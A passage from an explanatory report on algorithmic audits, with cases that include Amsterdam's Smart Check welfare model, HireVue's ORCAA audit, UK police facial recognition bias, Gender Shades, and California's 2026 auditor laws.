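Even honest auditors cannot remove the problem if the client decides which results to publish. Suppose a tool advances 50 percent of men and 37.5 percent of women, a true impact ratio of 0.75. An audit of 200 men and 200 women has nearly a 30 percent chance of finding a ratio of 0.8 or more. A company that quietly commissions three such audits, each on different applicants, has more than a 60 percent chance of getting at least one such result to show customers.

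Critics use the term "audit washing" when a weak audit is used to make a system look trustworthy. Casper and colleagues warn that poor audits can create unjustified trust and discourage further scrutiny, so a bad audit may be worse than none. They count audits based only on queries as poor. That seems too sweeping for paired tests, which gave strong evidence of discrimination without any access, but the criticism is fair when a company advertises a few reassuring queries as a full audit.

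Defenders of paid audits reply that cooperation is often the only way to get internal data. Bommasani and colleagues, for example, could study the pymetrics applications only under an agreement with the company. Casper and colleagues partly agree, writing that without legal requirements, developers have strong reasons to limit access because an audit could expose poor performance and lead to lawsuits. As far as the public knew in early 2024, outside audits of the most advanced models had relied on queries and limited documentation.

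The terms of an audit matter as well as who pays for it. An auditor whose fee depends on the result has a much worse conflict of interest than one who is paid the same either way. It also matters who can veto publication and whether the final report lists what the auditor asked to see but did not get. Casper and colleagues want audits to disclose the auditors' access and methods, because readers need this information to interpret the results.

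### Compulsory access and publication

Auditors with a legal right of access depend less on the company's goodwill. The European Union's Digital Services Act lets researchers request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines if they are studying certain risks to the public. A national regulator must first approve the researchers, who must be independent of commercial interests. The right does not cover an employer's hiring tool. It also would not by itself prevent an error like Facebook's, because the platform still extracts the data.

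The same law requires those platforms to pay for an independent audit every year, by an auditor they choose, and to publish the report. The auditor's fee cannot depend on the result, and no auditor can serve the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

A duty to publish makes bad results harder to hide, but someone has to enforce it. New York's rule produced few visible audits, and the state Comptroller found that the city had missed potential problems even in those. A law would also have to require companies to register each audit before the work begins, to stop them from commissioning three and publishing only the best.

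### What California enacted in 2026

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills regulating AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Both concern a "covered AI audit", which examines the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law.

The headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is misleading, because neither law requires a company to have its AI audited. The text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that nobody has to undergo an audit to develop or use AI in the state. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls it a voluntary framework.

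SB 813 creates a form of accreditation for auditors. By 1 January 2028 the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating them as "independent verification organizations". The criteria must cover auditors' expertise, independence and handling of conflicts of interest. Designated auditors may accept market rates from the companies they assess, but not payment that depends on the outcome. They must report each year on their methods and on relevant changes to their funding or governance. The law does not require them to publish their findings on each company.

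AB 1405 applies to a wider group. The agency must open a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. The final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) includes these rules:

- Auditors may not assess their own work or take on a client if a financial or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Reasonable pay for the audit does not by itself count as a conflict.
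- An auditing firm may not assign someone who, in the past 12 months, worked for the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
- The report must describe any important gaps in the evidence or access the auditor received.
- Auditors must keep the documents behind their results for at least ten years.

Licensed accountants who follow their own profession's standards are treated as meeting the independence rules. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit.

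The auditor gives the report to the audited company, and AB 1405 does not require either of them to publish it. The registry will list auditors and their methods, so the public may learn who is qualified to audit a hiring tool but not how well the tool did in its audit. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to the agency, which can remove the auditor from the registry after giving notice and a chance to respond.

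The two laws also leave most questions of liability to the courts. Under an early version of SB 813, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts hearing lawsuits over injury or property damage would have presumed that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care unless the person suing showed otherwise. This would have given companies a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for a lenient certifier. Under the final text, an audit that follows a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm.

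The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed both bills because it feared California would create a separate set of rules while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported the bills and called for mandatory national safety requirements.

### Systems that European providers assess themselves

The EU's AI Act makes assessment compulsory for high-risk systems, but in most cases the provider does it without an outside auditor. Article 43 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, divides the systems as follows:

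| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Tools for hiring and managing workers, education, credit scoring, public benefits, critical infrastructure, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections | The provider |
| Biometric systems, such as face identification and emotion recognition | The provider, if it fully applies official EU standards or specifications; otherwise an outside body |
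| AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices | Whoever those rules require, often an outside body |

Outside bodies, which the Act calls notified bodies, need official accreditation or a comparable check of their competence. For biometric systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, a public authority acts as the notified body.

The provider of the hiring tool would check its own quality management and technical documents against the Act's requirements, then sign a declaration that the tool complies. The duties for hiring tools start only in December 2027, so nobody yet knows how reliable these declarations will be. The European Commission can later extend outside assessment to the systems in the first row.

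The practical arguments for self-assessment are that the provider already has the model, the data and the staff who understand them, and that there may be too few qualified outsiders to examine every system before sale. The weakness is that the provider judges its own work, which California will forbid registered auditors to do.

The Act gives market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that enforce it, access to the provider's documentation and training data where they need it for their work. They can also demand the source code if other checks have proved insufficient. An authority could therefore see more of a hiring tool than most paid auditors do, but only after the tool has gone on sale and only if the authority decides to investigate.

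## Audited systems that failed, and audits that led to repairs

Amsterdam built its own model to screen welfare applications, held all the data, and tested the model for bias before relying on it. The city also gave journalists the code. Despite this access and testing, the model wrongly flagged some groups more often than others once it began screening live applications.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

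When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether the application needs investigating. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from a city official in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

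In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would take over the caseworker's first decision. The city hoped to carry out fewer investigations and find errors in a larger share of them, and it projected savings of €2.4 million a year. The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. It calculated a risk score from 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. It did not use sex, nationality or age.

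To test it, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators then re-examined the flagged applications to see which flags were wrong, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, calculated several fairness measures for this first model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
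| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest that the model was harder on non-Dutch applicants, but the last suggests that it was harder on Dutch ones. The figures imply that about 47 percent of the Dutch applicants and 60 percent of the others were labeled as needing investigation. Because these base rates are so far apart, the measures conflict, as they did for COMPAS.

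The city chose the second row, the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This measure is also practical, since it requires checking only the applications that the model flags. But it can make a model look better than it is. If 90 percent of a group's members need investigation, the model cannot wrongly flag more than 10 percent of the group, even if it flags everyone who does not.

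By the city's measure, the first model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30 percent more often than Dutch ones, and men 14 percent more often than women. It wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do before automating a decision. Unlike the model, the caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

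To correct the model, the city changed how much each past investigation counted in training. A common version of this method, called reweighting, uses the formula

weight = (cases in the group × cases with the label) ÷ (all cases × cases with both)

Suppose a city has 1,000 old cases, 600 of them about people with Western nationalities:

| | Cases | Weight of each | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
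| Western, needed investigation | 300 | 1.12 | 336 |
| Western, did not need it | 300 | 0.88 | 264 |
| Non-Western, needed investigation | 260 | 0.86 | 224 |
| Non-Western, did not need it | 140 | 1.26 | 176 |

Before weighting, 50 percent of the Western cases and 65 percent of the non-Western ones needed investigation. After weighting, the share was 56 percent for both, so the model is less likely to treat a fact associated with nationality as a sign of error.

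After Amsterdam reweighted its data, the false positive shares for Western and non-Western applicants were almost the same. In internal tests, the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. According to the city's public register entry, *Researchworthiness*, the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on "almost all sensitive characteristics".

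The Participation Council, one of the groups the city consulted, disagreed. Its 15 members include welfare recipients and their advocates, and it had persuaded the city to use fewer variables and to drop age. In March 2022 it still called for an end to the experiment, arguing that the project was disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

### What the live pilot found

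The pilot ran in 2023, from April to July according to the register and from June to August according to Lighthouse, and covered nearly 1,600 applications. This time the model wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also sent more people to investigators than the caseworkers had, and was hardly better at identifying applications with errors.

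The model probably flagged too many people because more than half of the old cases in its training data needed investigation, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7 percent of welfare recipients. A model trained on such data will predict far too many errors among ordinary applicants. Lighthouse points out that a higher cut-off could have fixed this, but finds the reversed bias harder to explain.

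Part of the reversal could be chance, and Lighthouse reports no significance test. If 800 men and 800 women applied and the model wrongly flagged 10 percent of the men, a gap of 22 percent in either direction would arise by chance about 15 percent of the time. If it wrongly flagged 20 percent of the men, such a gap would arise by chance about 4 percent of the time. The applicants may also have differed from those of 2021, or the investigators may have judged them differently. The city acknowledged that what counted as "investigation-worthy" was open to subjective interpretation.

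The reweighting also had a side effect that the city did not look for. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and Lighthouse found that the gap widened after the reweighting. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned about this kind of problem, arguing that balancing the data by nationality would not guarantee fairness for groups such as migrant women.

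Lighthouse had to trust the city for these figures. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the tests itself and gave Lighthouse the totals. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results, though Lighthouse saw no sign that anyone had adjusted the numbers.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said that continuing with a biased algorithm would have been very difficult to justify. The project manager, Paul de Koning, had wanted about 12 more months to refine it. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

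### Failure or success

This could be called a success because Amsterdam decided in advance what to measure, kept measuring after launch, and stopped when the results were bad. Rotterdam told Lighthouse that it had never tested whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias. Amsterdam exposed few people to a faulty system compared with either of them.

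Critics of the project answer that the city spent the money and years on a system that welfare recipients had opposed from the start. De Zwart's more basic objection is that the city used every tool that advocates of responsible AI recommend and still went ahead with a fundamentally bad idea. A bias test cannot resolve that objection, because it doesn't examine whether the city should score applicants at all.

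The bias test measured the model's behaviour on applications from 2021 and 2022 well enough, but it did not reliably predict the model's behaviour in 2023, so it could not support the claim of equal treatment. The pilot revealed this, and in that respect the auditing worked. It is less clear that stopping use of the model made welfare screening fairer. The city went back to caseworkers, who also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, according to the city's own test. Its promised report on human bias has been postponed several times.

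### HireVue's audit and its press release

HireVue sells software that scores job applicants on recorded video interviews and online games. It hired O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a firm led by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, to examine the software in April and May 2020. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers one use of one product line, the ready-made assessments for early-career candidates. The software scored these candidates on eight qualities, such as adaptability and teamwork, and ranked them. The highest-ranked went on to an in-person interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and people reviewed the rest.

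ORCAA describes its method as "an extended conversation". It read HireVue's documents and interviewed people with a stake in the software, including HireVue staff, a client and organisations representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates. It then sorted their concerns on a grid and agreed on remedies with the company. It also found that the models accurately predicted the scores that trained human reviewers or psychometric tests would have given, but this is little evidence of whether high scorers do the job well.

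The report concluded that HireVue's assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". It gives no selection rates or impact ratios for real candidates, but it does describe HireVue's rule for releasing an assessment. HireVue would withhold an assessment if a gap between groups was both large and statistically significant. If the evidence was partial or inconclusive, it could release the assessment with advice not to use it to disqualify anyone. For example, if 30 of 60 men and 22 of 60 women passed, the impact ratio would be 0.73, but the gap would not be statistically significant, so HireVue could still release the assessment with that advice.

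The audit did lead HireVue to change how its software handled very short answers. The software had set aside about 5 percent of videos for human review because they contained too little to score. An analysis prompted by the audit found that this share varied by ethnicity, largely because minority candidates more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know." HireVue checked that its training data included enough short answers and then let the software score them, which closed the gap in who received human review. But the report does not cover whether these candidates did better or worse when software scored them.

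ORCAA wrote that its HireVue audit was "not a comprehensive audit", that it had not covered assessments custom-built for clients, and that the chosen case was not necessarily "common or representative". ORCAA had encouraged HireVue to pick a difficult case because difficult cases are more informative. It also took the company's word on which remedies were in place.

In its January 2021 press release, HireVue (2021) called the same case "a representative use case". ORCAA had written "The assessments work as advertised", which HireVue quoted as "[HireVue] assessments work as advertised". The change makes a finding about one product line look like a verdict on everything the company sold. The release also mentions more than 700 customers and 18 million video interviews. It links to the report but leaves out all of ORCAA's qualifications.

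A month later The Markup's *Can auditing eliminate bias from algorithms* (2021) used the episode to ask whether audits make algorithms less biased or simply provide good publicity. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, a review of early hiring audits, concluded that auditing would not produce accountability on its own.

The audit does not show whether HireVue's software was fair in use. The failure was in the public description of the result. ORCAA bears a small share of the blame, because its headline finding is easy to quote without the scope and its report ends by praising HireVue for volunteering.

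### Facial recognition on the Police National Database

Police in the UK use face-matching software to search about 19 million photographs taken of people in custody. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, such as a security camera image, and the software returns the most similar faces. Forces run about 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The Home Office says it added face matching to the Police National Database in 2013 and upgraded it in 2021.

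The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, to test the current software. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, and a database of about 180,000 custody images with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. The laboratory ran searches for each volunteer both with and without their picture in the database.

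The software gives every pair of faces a similarity score, and police can set a threshold below which it returns nothing. In this test the false match rate is the share of searches that returned at least one face above the threshold although the person was not in the database:

| Threshold | Right person found, all groups | False matches, white | False matches, Asian | False matches, Black | False matches, Black women |
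|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

News reports said the software produced false matches for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women, based on rates of 9.9 percent and 0.1 percent at a threshold of 0.80. The 0.1 percent probably represents about one search, so the ratio is very uncertain. At a threshold of 0.70, the ratio falls to about 5 because the rate for white women rises to 14.9 percent, but the difference grows from about 10 percentage points to 57. Black men had a false match rate of only 0.4 percent at 0.80, so the overall figure for Black people does not show the large difference between the sexes.

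A false match harms someone in the database, who may become a suspect, rather than the unknown person in the submitted picture. The two people look similar and are usually of the same sex and ethnicity. The laboratory therefore also estimated who would appear as the top false match if the submitted pictures had the same demographic mix as arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would be 9 percent of those wrongly suggested, although the arrest figures the laboratory used imply that they are only about 1 percent of people arrested. White men would be 29 percent, compared with 69 percent of arrests. Part of this difference comes from the test database, which contained as many Black women as white men.

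The real database is about 100 times larger than the one in the test, so each search has more chances of a false match. If every comparison carried the same independent risk, a false match rate of 0.1 percent in the test would become about 10 percent in a search of 19 million images. Most of the test pictures were also sharper than a frame from a security camera. The percentages in the table are therefore better evidence of differences between groups than of how often police get a false match.

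### What the police did with the result

The laboratory's report came out on 4 December 2025, but police chiefs had known the main finding since September 2024. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, describes internal documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council. The council first ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the order the next month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

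The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56 to 14 percent. At 25,000 searches a month, the number with a possible match would fall from 14,000 to 3,500. The council's documents described the effect on operations as significant and negative. A police representative later said the decision to return to the lower threshold was "not taken lightly" and was meant to protect the public, according to DESIblitz.

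The number of useful leads the police would have lost is unclear. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7 of every 100 correct matches. If the same was true of real searches, most of the results that disappeared were wrong. But correct matches from blurred pictures also tend to score low, so the higher threshold may have removed many of them.

The Home Office wrote that the software was more likely to wrongly include some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to say which threshold was in use, but the Home Office said that, at the setting police used, the software would find the right person in over 99 percent of searches if that person was in the database. In the laboratory's results, only thresholds of about 0.80 or lower reach that rate. If the two statements describe the same test, the "limited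 set of circumstances" included the setting police normally used.

Officials were also slow to tell others about the bias. According to a parliamentary answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, ministers first learned of it in October 2024 and received the final report in April 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, heard about it only in late November 2025. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO called this disappointing, given its regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Wilding and Boffey report that Home Office tests in 2022 had already found more false matches for women than for men, and differences between racial groups.

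The police had options besides raising the threshold. The software dates from 2020, and the manufacturer has updated it several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office bought a different algorithm, which it said could run at settings with no significant differences between groups, and planned to try it in early 2026. Meanwhile, it relied on human checks. A trained operator and then an investigator must compare the faces, and investigators must find other evidence before acting. The police reissued their guidance on these checks, and as of November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches.

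In November 2026 the police inspectorate for England and Wales reported on how well those human checks worked. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of a Guardian article, some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead, not evidence, and some did too little further checking before acting. In a few cases, officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. A week before the article appeared, the Home Office had announced new legislation and an independent watchdog in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

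The laboratory's test did what an audit should do, and the failure came afterwards. Essex Police, by contrast, paused its use of live facial recognition, which scans passers-by, after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

### Gender Shades and its follow-up

An earlier audit of face software had a much better result. For *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells Face++. The products classified faces as male or female. The researchers didn't need the companies' cooperation, because anyone could submit pictures and see the output.

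Face datasets at the time consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, so the researchers built their own from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three Nordic countries. They labelled each person as male or female and rated skin tone on a six-point scale that dermatologists use. Then they split the results by sex and skin tone together. All three products had error rates below 1 percent for lighter-skinned men and above 20 percent for darker-skinned women.

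In August 2018, about six months after publication, Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They added Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos, which the first audit had not covered:

| | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same, August 2018 | Error for lighter-skinned men, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
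| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | 0.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | 0.0% |

The three companies named in the first audit had all released new versions and reduced the gap. Amazon and Kairos, which that audit had not named, had gaps about as wide as the named companies had a year earlier. Researchers later used Amazon's product, Rekognition, to label the sex of faces in CommonPool.

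Raji and Buolamwini attributed the improvement partly to public pressure. That is plausible, because IBM and Microsoft responded publicly to the first audit and announced improvements within months. But nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too, from a worse starting point. The second test reused the portraits from the first, so a company could have tuned its product to such pictures. Well-lit official portraits are also easier to classify than ordinary snapshots.

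Repeating the test was still worthwhile. IBM had reported a new error rate of about 3.5 percent for darker-skinned women, using similar pictures it had collected itself, but the independent test measured 17 percent.

Amazon objected that guessing someone's sex is a different task from identifying a person, and that the researchers had tested an old version. The first point is correct, and it limits what the audit can show about policing, because a product could guess everyone's sex correctly and still confuse two Black women with each other. Biometric Update credits the audit with prompting the US standards agency, NIST, to start testing face recognition for differences between groups in 2019.

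### Sorting the failures by cause

| Cause | Case | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong scope | HireVue | The audit covered one use of one product line |
| Wrong data | Amsterdam | Over half of the training cases needed investigation, far more than among ordinary applicants |
| Change after the audit | Amsterdam | A correction that worked on applications from 2021 and 2022 did not hold in 2023 |
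| Overstated claims | HireVue | The press release called the audited case representative |
| Overstated claims | UK police | The Home Office described the bias as limited to certain circumstances but withheld the threshold |
| Findings without consequences | UK police | The police reversed the remedy after a month |

The HireVue entries are settled, because anyone can compare the audit report with the press release, but Amsterdam's third row is partly a guess. The corrected model was balanced on the older applications but not on the live ones, so something other than the model differed. That could be the applicants, the investigators' judgements or chance.

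Earlier cases had the same causes. The health-care algorithm had the wrong data, since it predicted cost instead of illness. The outside audit of pymetrics was too narrow to cover the company's models in live use. In New York, findings had no consequences because enforcement was weak.

The causes also differ in who could have prevented them. Better statistics might have helped Amsterdam, for example from a larger trial on recent applications, run before the live pilot and without consequences for applicants. The measurements of the UK police software were already good enough to act on, so better statistics would not have helped there.

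Gender Shades and the police test both found by far the highest error rates among darker-skinned or Black women. Gender Shades published its results with the companies' names, and customers could switch to a competitor. The police result was not made public for more than a year, and the people the software wrongly suggested as suspects had no way to find out or to choose another system.
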